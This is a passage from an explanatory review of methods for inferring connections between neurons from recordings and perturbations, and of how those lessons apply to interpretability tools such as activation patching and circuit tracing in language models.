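The first term now lies entirely on one side of zero and the second entirely on the other. Keeping only the first term's side and multiplying by c_i/c_j gives V_ij.

They also prove a stronger result for complete recordings. If C is known exactly for every pair of neurons at every frequency, only one V is consistent with it. The proof requires that no connection acts instantly, that the network is stable, and that each neuron's own fluctuations are independent of the others'. Under these conditions, timing determines the direction of connections, which snapshots leave ambiguous.

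Even then, the result is the effective coupling, not the synaptic weight. To compare the strengths of synapses onto different neurons, an experimenter would also need to know the neurons' gains.

### A test with 80% of the neurons hidden

Wakhloo and Mizera tested their method on a network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory integrate-and-fire neurons. About 10% of the possible connections existed, so each neuron had roughly 100 inputs. Excitatory synapses had an average strength of about 0.32 mV, and inhibitory ones were four times as strong. Transmission delays varied from 0.75 to 5 milliseconds, and each neuron received independent external noise.

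The estimator had the spikes of 150 excitatory and 50 inhibitory neurons for 5.6 hours. About 80 of each neuron's 100 inputs therefore came from hidden neurons. The procedure was:

1. Cut the recording into 8-second segments and calculate each pair's spectra and cross-spectrum from 1 to 500 cycles per second (Hz).
2. Represent V_ij and V_ji as smooth curves in time, each starting after an adjustable delay.
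3. Find the curves and delays that best satisfy the high-frequency approximation between about 8 and 500 Hz.
4. Choose the length and flexibility of the curves by how well they predict correlations in parts of the recording left out of the fit.

The last step doesn't use the true wiring, so the test is fairer than some earlier benchmarks, in which settings or thresholds were chosen by comparing the results with the known connections.

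Wakhloo and Mizera scored the result by adding up each inferred coupling over its first 10 milliseconds and comparing the sum with the true effective coupling, which they calculated from the synapses and the theoretical gains. The correlation between true and inferred strengths was 0.86 for excitatory synapses and 0.99 for inhibitory ones.

The difference probably comes mostly from random error, which is about the same for weak and strong synapses. A synapse a quarter as strong needs roughly 16 times as much recording for the same relative precision. Longer recordings should therefore improve the excitatory estimates, if the high-frequency approximation is accurate enough.

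These are very good results with so many neurons hidden. But a correlation between inferred and true strengths doesn't show how many false connections a threshold would produce, which matters most in a sparse network. The test also covered only one kind of network in one state. Its outside noise was independent for each neuron, so the neurons shared no external input.

In networks where strong excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, a common model of cortex, the proof requires frequencies high enough that ω^p is much larger than √N, with ω measured relative to the membrane's own timescale. For a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 inputs and the 20-millisecond membrane time constant used in the test, this means frequencies well above about 80 to 170 Hz, but the fit started at 8 Hz. Wakhloo and Mizera note that a much lower range worked than their calculation suggested. This is useful in practice,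 but only the simulation supports using the lower range, since the proof doesn't cover it.

Limiting the range also weakens the guarantee of a unique answer. Many curves can match the data equally well between 8 and 500 Hz but differ outside that range. The fit yields one of them because the couplings are assumed to be smooth and to have only a few adjustable features.

### What the method requires

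The network has to be large. Its activity has to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, and asynchronous, meaning that the neurons don't fire together in large groups. The connections can combine randomness with overall structure, such as different average strengths for excitatory and inhibitory cells, but the activity patterns associated with that structure must remain steady and return to normal after a disturbance.

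Passive recordings can recover the connections even when neurons share external input, as long as the input's correlations fade quickly enough at high frequencies. If shared input arrives through ordinary synapses, the synapse and membrane filter it at each of the two neurons. Its contribution therefore falls as fast as that of a two-step path and has little effect on the high-frequency fit.

Sharper shared input could still cause errors. With the same exponents for integrate-and-fire neurons, white noise injected directly into two cells would produce a correlation that falls only as 1/ω. The correlation from a direct connection falls faster, as 1/ω^1.5, so using higher frequencies would make the problem worse. To rely on the method, an experimenter would need some reason to think that the shared input is smooth enough.

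Precise spike times are also essential. Measuring frequencies up to 500 Hz requires at least 1,000 samples per second, which rules out ordinary calcium imaging. Electrodes are fast enough, but the blind period of spike sorting can be longer than the shortest delays in this simulation, as it was in the monkey recordings.

High frequencies remove the effects of indirect paths but also weaken the signal from direct connections. In the test, averaging over the 5.6-hour recording leaves a random error of about 0.8% at each frequency, on the scale of a correlation coefficient, and this error stays about the same as the signal weakens. The fit reduces the error by combining hundreds of frequencies, but detecting weak synapses still requires long recordings, during which the wiring and the state of the network must not change much.

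The proof doesn't contradict the bias that Das and Fiete found in the ring, because it excludes nonlinear collective dynamics such as the ring's bumps of activity. Large groups of neurons in the ring switch between firing and silence together, so their correlations don't shrink with network size as the theory assumes, and the remainders of different neurons may not be nearly independent.

Wakhloo and Mizera speculate that their high-frequency method works more widely, as long as these collective patterns change slowly enough. This is plausible, because slow changes contribute little at high frequencies. If bumps drift over seconds while synapses act within milliseconds, their effects might be separable. But a bump also determines which neurons are close enough to threshold to respond, so the gains would change as it moved. Running the method on the ring simulation, with the same wiring and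 different recurrent strengths, would test the conjecture directly.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

Another approach is to infer only whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, not its strength. Karbasi, Salavati and Vetterli (2018), in *Learning neural connectivity from firing activity*, developed an algorithm that does this for integrate-and-fire neurons.

The algorithm examines one receiving neuron at a time. It filters the recorded spikes of the other neurons to imitate their effect on the membrane, which gives a list of inputs for each time bin. The weighted sum of those inputs should have been above the threshold if the receiving neuron fired in that bin, and below it if not. Each bin therefore provides one inequality that the weights should satisfy.

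Noise and hidden neurons usually make it impossible to satisfy all the inequalities. The algorithm instead looks for small weights that violate them as little as possible:

minimize ‖w‖ + Σ_t max(0, 1 − A_t w)

Here A_t contains the filtered inputs in bin t, with their signs reversed if the receiver did not fire. The first term keeps the weights small, and the second penalizes violations and near-violations. The problem can be solved in blocks, so the whole recording doesn't have to fit in memory.

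Karbasi and colleagues prove that, as the recording gets longer, the probability that a real connection gets the correct sign approaches 1. The assumed filter doesn't have to match the true one exactly, but the two must satisfy a mathematical condition on how similar they are. The result also extends to neurons that fire randomly, as long as more input always makes them more likely to fire. The other assumptions are:

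- Every recorded neuron keeps firing throughout the recording.
- Noise averages to zero, and its values at distant times are uncorrelated.
- Hidden neurons fire independently of one another.
- The weights from hidden neurons average to zero, so excitation and inhibition balance.
- Each hidden neuron's activity at one time is uncorrelated with its activity much later.

Karbasi and colleagues think the strictest condition on hidden activity is probably that hidden neurons be independent. In a recurrent network, hidden neurons influence one another and share inputs, so this condition can hold only approximately. The effects of hidden input also average out only if that input is unrelated to the recorded senders. Otherwise, a hidden neuron that strongly excites both a sender and its receiver could make a weak inhibitory synapse look excitatory.

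The guarantee is also limited to the signs of connections that exist. It does not constrain what the algorithm returns for unconnected pairs, so an estimator could satisfy it and still report many false connections. Separating real connections from absent ones requires a threshold or clustering step, which the theorem does not cover.

Karbasi and colleagues tested the algorithm on spikes from Zaytsev and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. The inferred weights of excitatory, inhibitory and absent connections separated more clearly as the recording got longer. Averaging five runs with different settings gave an almost perfect ROC curve. But the curve covers only the incoming connections of one neuron, so it shows little about how accuracy varies across the network.

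Removing the spikes of randomly chosen neurons from the data lowered recall more than precision, so the algorithm missed more real connections but remained fairly accurate about the ones it reported. This is encouraging, since the theorem doesn't rule out false connections. But these simulations had weakly correlated activity and independent outside input, conditions close to those the proof requires.

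## How much does it help to disturb the circuit?

Passive methods can account for hidden neurons only with assumptions about them, for example that they fire independently or that their effects fade at high frequencies. An experimenter who can change a chosen neuron's activity needs fewer such assumptions.

### What an imposed change reveals

In an earlier example, a hidden neuron drove neuron 1 after one step and neuron 2 after two, and the recording looked exactly like one from a circuit with a real synapse of 0.2 from neuron 1 to neuron 2. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin at every step, independently of the hidden neuron, and adds 1 to neuron 1's activity when it lands heads. If the synapse is real, neuron 2's activity one step later is on average 0.2 higher after heads than after tails, whereas the two averages are equal if the correlation came from the hidden neuron.

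Disturbing the circuit can also distinguish between larger-scale mechanisms. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes two brain areas that are always active together or silent together, so recordings of their overall activity can't show whether one drives the other or each drives the other. Silencing the second area should leave the first area's activity unchanged if the connections run only from first to second, and change it if they run both ways.

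A response to stimulation does not prove a direct connection, however. Adding an imposed input u to the linear model gives x = Wx + ξ + u. Averaging over many repetitions removes the noise and leaves a response of (I − W)⁻¹u, so pushing neuron j by one unit changes neuron i by the corresponding entry of

A = (I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + …

The covariance contains terms such as WWᵀ, which represent common input. The response to perturbing a neuron doesn't contain these terms, but it still includes effects relayed through other neurons, so the perturbation can change the activity of neurons that receive no synapse from the perturbed one.

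If the experimenter disturbs each neuron in turn and records every neuron's response, the weights are W = I − A⁻¹, where A is the response matrix. If some neurons are hidden, the same calculation on the recorded neurons gives effective weights, W_eff, which include connections relayed through hidden neurons but not the errors from hidden common input. The calculation requires accurate response measurements and disturbances small enough for the network to respond linearly.

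Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, used the same matrix A to show how much a measured influence can differ from the direct connection. Their simplest circuit has two excitatory groups of neurons and one inhibitory group. Connections between excitatory neurons have strength J, those from excitatory to inhibitory neurons have strength αJ, and inhibitory connections have strength −gJ. With g = 2, pushing one excitatory group changes the other by

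[J + 2J²(1 − α)] / [1 + 4J²(α − 1)]

If J is 0.5, the influence is 0.5 for α = 1, 0 for α = 2 and −0.17 for α = 3. The direct connection is excitatory and equally strong in all three cases, but stronger excitation of the inhibitory group reduces the influence to zero and then makes it negative.

Something similar may happen in mouse visual cortex. Excitatory neurons that respond to similar images connect to each other more often and more strongly, yet in experiments, stimulating one neuron mostly suppressed others with similar responses. In a larger model, Sadeh and Clopath reproduced this suppression when excitatory and inhibitory neurons with similar responses were strongly connected. Only pairs with very similar responses excited each other overall. A negative influence between two excitatory neurons is therefore no evidence against an excitatory synapse between them.

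### Sampling just after suppression

Das and Fiete proposed a simpler intervention to reduce the bias they had found in strongly recurrent networks. The experimenter suppresses the network with one signal that reaches many cells, lifts the suppression, and records activity before patterns such as the ring's bumps can re-form. Fiete Lab points out that this avoids detailed holographic stimulation, in which a shaped laser beam targets individually chosen neurons.

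The purpose of the suppression is to reset the network. After the release, each neuron's own noise acts as a series of small independent pushes, whose effects have had little time to spread. A linear network shows why this helps:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + noise

The unit of time is how long a neuron's activity takes to decay without input. If every neuron starts at x = 0 and receives independent noise of the same strength, the correlation between neurons i and j a short time t later is approximately t(W_ij + W_ji)/2. Relays and common input involve a second step, so their contributions grow only as t². Lünsmann and colleagues' proof for weakly coupled networks uses the same argument, with coupling strength in place of time.

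For an illustration, take the weights of the Mexican-hat ring, scaled so that their largest eigenvalue is 0.95:

| Time since release | Correlation 10 positions apart (connected) | Correlation 50 positions apart (unconnected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | −0.22 | 0.12 |
| Steady state | −0.28 | 0.21 |

At first, only the connected pair is noticeably correlated. The false correlation appears later, as the four-bump pattern develops. (The steady-state values are smaller than those in the earlier table because the noise here changes constantly, so the network never settles into its full response to any one input.)

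Early sampling should also limit the error caused by model mismatch. The error in the inferred couplings is C⁻¹δ, and inverting C does not magnify δ much when the neurons are only weakly correlated. This helps explain Das and Fiete's suggestion, quoted in Medical Xpress, that with enough data from outside equilibrium, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to equilibrium data.

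Collecting enough data can take hours. In the linear ring, measuring a correlation of −0.04 with the same relative precision as one of −0.28 takes roughly 60 times as many independent snapshots, and each release provides only one snapshot at a given delay. If a cycle of suppression and release takes one second, 10,000 cycles take almost three hours and give a standard error of 0.01, a quarter of the size of the weaker correlation.

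The suppressive signal is also a common input. Comparing snapshots taken at the same delay after different releases removes its average effect, but not the effect of differences in its strength between releases. The gains may also be unusual when the network is just becoming active again, so the inferred couplings may not apply to its normal state.

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Das and Fiete write only that the method "might ameliorate inference bias". The best time to sample probably depends on the system. In simulated microbial populations, *Species abundance correlations carry limited information about microbial network interactions* found that a perturbation could improve inference from correlations, but that samples taken right after its onset usually gave worse results. This doesn't contradict Das and Fiete, because the onset of a disturbance is different from the release from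 one, but it is a reason to test the timing for each kind of network.

### Adding random input

In their 2019 preprint, Das and Fiete also suggested injecting strong noise into the network. Simeon tested a related idea on simulated networks of 12 neurons over 900 time steps. A simulated rhythm generator drove each network, and some neurons also received random stimulation that was independent for each neuron and time step. Simeon estimated connectivity using linear lagged regression, combining covariances from sessions that recorded different subsets of the neurons.

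Without stimulation, the error exceeded 4 when each session measured two-thirds or all of the neurons, which is worse than the error of about 0.54 from guessing. Stimulation at a strength of about 0.5 reduced the error to about 0.03, but the error rose again above a strength of 2. When each session measured only a third of the neurons, stimulation made little difference.

Without stimulation, the rhythm generator drove the neurons in only a few fixed patterns, so inverting the covariance matrix magnified small errors, as it did in the ring. Random input made the activity more varied.

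Simeon attributes the harm from strong stimulation to noise drowning out the signal. Another possible cause is that stronger input lowers the average slope of tanh, which, by the Stein–Price identity, shrinks the inferred weights.

These results come from a small, single-author preprint whose text is sometimes inconsistent. For example, it calls the sigmoid nonlinearity the worst, with an error of 0.14, but gives errors of about 0.19 for two others. The general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers because the mathematics predicts it. The preprint acknowledges that independent input to each neuron is the most favorable kind of stimulation. Such input is hard to deliver in a living brain.

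### When light reaches many neurons at once

Researchers usually stimulate neurons in a living brain with optogenetics. They genetically modify the neurons to produce light-sensitive proteins, so that a flash of light makes them fire. Light from an optical fibre reaches many neurons at once, so it becomes a common input itself.

Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, calculated how far this effect extends. Light intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from the fibre, but the number of neurons at a given distance grows with the square of that distance. The current that the light produces in each neuron falls more slowly than the intensity, so if all the neurons are light-sensitive, the light causes more total activation 500 micrometres from the fibre than 100 micrometres from it.

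Suppose a flash makes neurons A and B fire, and only B excites neuron C. C then tends to fire after A, so a cross-correlogram shows a false connection from A to C. To avoid this error, Lepperød and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method from econometrics. An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause but has no other link to the outcome.

Their instrument is the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron can't fire again. If A fired just before a flash, it can't respond to the flash, although its neighbors still can. Flashes that catch A in its refractory period therefore show what happens when the light reaches everything except A. The estimated influence of A on C is

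β = [P(C fires | A ready) − P(C fires | A refractory)] / P(A fires | A ready)

The denominator corrects for flashes that fail to make A fire. Suppose a flash makes A fire 80% of the time when A is ready, and C fires after 30% of flashes whether or not A is ready. The estimate for A is then 0. Suppose B also responds 80% of the time when ready, but C fires after 30% of flashes when B is ready and 22% when B is refractory. The estimate for B is then (0.30 − 0.22)/0.8 = 0.1.

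The method depends on several assumptions:

- Being refractory changes how the neuron responds to the flash.
- It affects the receiving neuron only through that response.
- The refractory state and the receiver's firing have no common cause.
- Either the effects are linear, or being refractory never makes a neuron more likely to respond.

The first assumption is safe, but the third can fail when activity rises across the network, because A is then more likely to have just fired and C is more likely to fire soon. In a simulation of three neurons, this made the estimated connection from A to C slightly negative, although no such connection existed. Lepperød and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting C's firing in the preceding 2 milliseconds, a technique called difference in differences. The combined method correctly detected a connection from B and none from A, while ordinary regression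 and the cross-correlogram both falsely indicated one from A.

The second assumption is doubtful for connected neurons. The spike that makes B refractory also excites C. In these simulations a spike's effect lasts up to 5 milliseconds, so it can overlap with the period used to detect C's response to the flash.

Lepperød and colleagues then stimulated five excitatory neurons at a time in 480 larger networks that varied in size, stimulus strength and connection strength. The combined method had significantly lower errors than any alternative. Its errors grew when the neurons were more strongly correlated, so stimulation did not fully remove that problem. Errors also grew when the light stimulated more of the neurons.

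A low average error can be misleading. As outside excitation increased, the cross-correlogram's error appeared to shrink, but only because its estimates moved toward zero for every pair. It still distinguished connected from unconnected pairs less well than the combined method did. The true values also came from simulations of just two neurons, so they include only direct effects. Some of the measured error may therefore reflect real indirect influence, which Lepperød and colleagues count as part of what the method should estimate.

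The main practical obstacle is the amount of data needed. The estimates took about a million flashes to converge, or about 14 hours of continuous stimulation at one flash every 50 milliseconds. The method also estimated the strength of inhibitory connections less accurately than ordinary regression with the same subtraction. One likely reason is that an inhibitory neuron has a visible effect only when the receiving neuron would otherwise have fired.

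Lepperød and colleagues had no suitable recordings with known connections to test the method on. They think it is better suited to small or sparse circuits, or to experiments that stimulate perhaps ten neurons, than to densely stimulated mammalian cortex.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Stimulating a single neuron avoids this kind of common input. Two-photon stimulation comes close to this. A tightly focused laser activates light-sensitive proteins only in a volume about the size of one cell. Holographic versions can target several cells at once. Lepperød and colleagues call stimulation of the sending neuron the gold standard for measuring its influence, but note that it is technically difficult and may cover few cells.

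In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons across the head of a worm whose wiring anatomists have mapped. In each of 113 worms, they applied two-photon stimulation to one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes while recording the others by calcium imaging. This covered 23,433 ordered pairs, or 66% of those possible among the 188 neurons in the head. They tested each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times.

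The criteria for reporting an influence were strict, and 1,310 pairs, about 6%, met them. Randi and colleagues call these pairs "functionally connected", by which they mean a measured causal influence, not just a correlation. They also ran a separate test for the absence of an influence and left many pairs undecided. This is more informative than using a single threshold, which would count a weak result as evidence that no connection exists.

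The measured influences differed considerably from the anatomical map. Directly wired pairs were more likely than others to show an influence, but many showed none. For pairs that did show an influence, the shortest path through the wiring averaged 2.1 steps, so many signals probably travelled through other neurons.

Synapse counts describe only direct connections, so comparing the influences with them would be unfair. Randi and colleagues instead simulated the worm's network from its wiring, stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with the measured ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses, but overall the simulation was less accurate than predicting the same average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs of the known connections to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor.

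One reason is that neurons can influence each other without a synapse. They release signalling molecules, including small proteins called neuropeptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid to other cells. In mutant worms with a defect in this release, the measured influences matched the wiring somewhat better. For example, stimulating the neuron RID in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that receive no direct synapse from it, but these responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way, which they consider a lower bound.

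An estimator could measure every influence between a worm's neurons correctly and still disagree with the map of synapses, because the map doesn't include every way that one neuron can affect another. In simulated networks, W usually does. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about the dynamics, or from the experiment. The worms were immobilized, and their genetic modifications made them much less active than normal worms. Responses also varied between trials and between animals, sometimes in sign.

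Randi and colleagues predicted correlations in the spontaneous activity of unstimulated worms more accurately from the measured influences than from the wiring. The atlas can also be used to test models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map that can be compared with the measured one.

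In principle, the formula W = I − A⁻¹ could turn such an atlas into a map of direct influences. But a third of the pairs are missing, and the calculation assumes a linear network in a steady state. Randi and colleagues suggest that inferring direct connections might require less noisy data than theirs. Calcium imaging is also too slow to separate direct responses from relayed ones by timing, and the atlas averages each response over 30 seconds, long enough for a signal to pass through many neurons.

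## What do the results mean for reading causal structure from artificial networks?

Mapping the influences between neurons in the worm took 113 animals and left a third of the pairs untested, whereas the same experiment in an artificial neural network takes a few lines of code.

An artificial network consists of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation, which is roughly analogous to a firing rate. A common function is the ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task, and anyone who has the finished network can read them.

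Researchers know the wiring of every artificial network. They can also record every unit, repeat an input exactly and change any activation. But they don't know which connections matter for a given behavior, such as completing a sentence about basketball. A large language model has billions of weights, and the effect of each depends on the activations of the units it joins.

### Which problems carry over from the brain?

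| Problem in neural recordings | In an artificial network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common input | Remains, because many units read the same earlier units | Follows from arithmetic, but its frequency in trained networks is unknown |
| Highly correlated units | Remains for any regression on activations | Analogy with simulated circuits |
| A substitute model that works differently | Remains | Tested in language models |
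| Hidden units | Avoidable by recording every unit | True by design |
| Unknown delays | Avoidable, because the order of computation is known | True by design |

The second row is an analogy because the bias Das and Fiete found came from strong recurrence, and many artificial networks have no loops. In those networks, the path series I + W + W² + … ends once the paths have crossed every layer. But the error formula, C⁻¹δ, doesn't depend on why units are correlated, so it applies whenever someone fits a slightly wrong linear model to highly correlated activations. The size of the error in a language model is unknown.

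### Two ways to be wrong in a six-unit network

Suppose units A, D and E are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. They feed two units in the next layer:

B = ReLU(A + D)

C = ReLU(A + E)

B and C each have a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is 0.25, so their correlation is 0.5, but no weight connects them. Ablating B (setting its activation to zero) does not change C on any of the eight possible inputs. Ablating A lowers both B and C whenever A was 1.

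Now add a unit with a large weight from A and a strongly negative baseline:

G = ReLU(5A − 10)

Because A is never greater than 1, the total is never above −5 and G is always 0, so deleting the largest weight in the network would change nothing.

| Pair | Weight | Correlation | Effect of ablating the first unit on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.71 | B falls by 1 whenever A was 1 |
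| B and C | None | 0.5 | None |
| A and G | 5 | Undefined, because G never varies | None |

Effective coupling, as defined earlier, is a weight multiplied by the receiver's gain. An inactive ReLU has a gain of zero, so the effective coupling from A to G is zero on every input. A researcher who forced A up to 3 would see G rise to 5, but no real input produces that value. Interventions can therefore make a connection look important even though it never affects the network's normal behavior.

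Controlling for A removes the false link between B and C, as it did in the three-neuron circuit. Controlling for every unit doesn't work here, because B is exactly A + D, with no noise of its own like the neurons in the linear circuit model had, and so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The researcher has to choose which units to control for, and the obvious way to choose is to look at the weights.

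### Graphs built from co-activation

Several groups have nevertheless borrowed functional connectivity from neuroscience. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) correlates the activations of every pair of units across a training set and uses the absolute values as a "functional connectome". The correlation links B and C, and taking absolute values makes positive and negative relationships look the same.

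Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, studied correlations between units in language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. They fed each model passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and correlated the activity of each pair of units in one layer across the tokens. They then trained a small predictor, or probe, to estimate from these correlations how well the model had predicted the passage. For GPT-2, the probe explained about 91% of the variation between passages, compared with 39% for a similar probe that used activations.

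This shows that the correlations contain information about performance, but not that they reveal connections. No weight joins two units in the same layer, so none of the graph's links is a direct connection. Zheng and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they distinguish functional from structural connections. Part of the probe's advantage may also come from its larger input, since a layer of 768 units has 294,528 distinct correlations but only 768 activations at each token.

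Their strongest evidence comes from an intervention on "hub" units, those with the strongest links to others. They set the top 1% in a middle layer of Qwen2.5 to zero, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by between 45.4% and 69.8%, depending on model size. Ablating random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and ablating the most active units did less damage than ablating the hubs.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models use their "topological structure". Their experiment shows that the hubs matter and that correlation was a good way to find them. But ablating a unit removes everything it sends to later layers, regardless of which units it correlates with in its own layer. The hubs may carry a signal that much of the network depends on, in which case their correlations with other units could be a by-product.

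In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used independent component analysis, a brain-imaging method that separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible. Each source has a set of units that tend to be active together. Masking key sets, typically less than 2% of the units, significantly impaired the models.

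The sets were less reproducible in larger models. Liu and colleagues derived ten template sets for each kind of text and looked for similar ones in 100 new samples. One template had 208 matches in GPT-2, but no template had more than 8 in the much larger ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and that short texts don't provide enough data to separate them. But the counts would also be low if the sets were unstable.

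### Activation patching

Activation patching tests influence directly by moving an activation from one run of a network to another. To find where a model represents an athlete's sport, for example, a researcher could:

1. Run the model on a sentence about a basketball player and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with a tennis player's name.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one unit's activation with the saved value.
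4. Measure how much the probability of "basketball" rises.

If the probability rises, that unit's activation affects the answer. Correlated units don't cause false positives, because patching directly changes only the chosen unit. Patching B in the six-unit network would have no effect on C.

The response to patching a unit includes effects along every path from that unit to the output, as it does when stimulating a neuron. To isolate one route, a researcher must hold the units on the other routes at their original values. This is much easier than in a brain, but it takes a separate run for each test. Attribution patching saves time by using gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. In the six-unit network, the gradient of G with respect to A is zero, so this method would correctly ignore the connection on normal inputs but miss the effect of raising A to 3.

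Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that patching generally doesn't provide a linear weight for each link. They also cite evidence that small changes in how the researcher ablates the rest of the network can greatly change the scores of proposed circuits.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted such weights, but between more meaningful parts than single units. One unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. This is called superposition. Their method therefore replaces units with learned "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "digital":

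1. Train a substitute, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that contain its ordinary units. A penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and add correction terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
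3. Calculate the link from each active feature to each later one as the source's activation multiplied by the weight between them.
4. Remove the features and links with little influence on the output.
5. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With the attention patterns frozen, the links into a feature add up exactly to its total input. Step 4 uses the same path series as the linear circuit model. If A contains the sizes of the links, scaled so that the links into each feature sum to 1, the influence over all paths is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the features and reduces the explained behavior by 20%.

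The graph for "36 + 59" in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku contains separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The first digit stayed the same, and the last became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, but the graph doesn't predict every detail.

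When one feature drives two later ones, the resulting correlation doesn't by itself create a link between them in these graphs. But the graphs can leave out real causes. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier word, because step 2 froze the attention pattern. The standard graph also omits inactive features, even though one feature's suppression of another can determine the answer.

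### Weights that do nothing

A graph for one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves on others. For that, researchers can examine the "virtual weights" between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Features read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers shared by most of the model's parts. The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the direction the source writes to and the direction the target reads from.

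With millions of features and at most thousands of numbers to represent them, the features' patterns have to overlap. Even random patterns of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions have inner products of about 0.03 in size, so almost every pair of features has some virtual weight. Because 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs, chance alone makes some of the weights large. These interference weights are a version of the connection from A to G. In Anthropic's 18-layer test model, many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

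*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse.

Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's average prediction error by only 0.01 nats. But size was a poor guide to which weights to remove, because helpful and harmful weights appeared across the whole range of sizes. The paper estimates that the expanded model has more helpful virtual weights than the original has parameters, so even a perfect filter might leave a diagram too large to understand.

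### Co-activation as a correction

Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by combining each virtual weight with activation statistics. In the simplest version, the corrected weight is

V_st × E[a_s × 1(a_t > 0)]

Here V_st is the virtual weight from source s to target t, a_s and a_t are their activations, E is the average over the data, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This formula avoids both errors in the six-unit network. B and C still get no link, because the weight between them is zero, which makes the product zero. A and G get no link because G is never active.

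The version they prefer gives more importance to strong activations of the target:

V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

With this score, many more of the strongest links made sense to the researchers. But some tiny virtual weights also scored highly, which brings back the problem of common input. If activations are 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the weight by the fraction of the target's active moments in which the source is also active. An interference weight of 0.05 between two features that overlap 90% of the time because they usually share a driver would score 0.045, while a useful weight of 0.5 with 5% overlap would score only 0.025.

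Inhibition causes the opposite error. When a source always silences its target, the two are never active together, so both formulas score their connection as zero.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) tested this kind of correction against a known answer. The team trained small networks to represent many features in fewer dimensions, such as 128 in 16. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the network's error by more than a small threshold, then tested how well raw weights and several activation-based scores identified the real ones. The scores looked much more promising when they gave important weights more credit than minor ones. Olah and colleagues describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

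They also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. The real weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Agreement between separately trained networks may therefore help identify interference, at least in simple cases, whereas agreement between two halves of a recording can't rule out a systematic bias.

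### Does the substitute work like the original?

A recurrent model fitted to recorded neurons can reproduce their activity with the wrong mechanism, and circuit tracing has the same risk. The largest substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The correction terms in step 2 force the two to agree exactly on the prompt being studied, so their agreement there is not evidence that they work the same way.

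Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared how the two models respond to changes. One layer after a change, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, they ablated features in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect.

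This is good evidence that the graphs are better than guesswork and that short paths are more trustworthy than long ones. However, the checks on individual graphs are partly circular. The interventions nearly guarantee that a direct link between two features will pass, so only the later effects really test the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations, have also replicated and extended the method. This makes it less likely that the graphs depend on one company's software, but a replicated graph can still have the wrong mechanism.

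If the true system is a simulation, researchers can compare mechanisms more directly. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* calculates how much a small change in each simulated neuron affects every other neuron's next state, in both the fitted model and the true circuit. It averages the results over 11 states, because a neuron that has reached its limit would otherwise appear to have no inputs. Researchers could make a similar comparison between a language model and its substitute on any prompt, though it would take a lot of computation for millions of features.

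### Several circuits for one behavior

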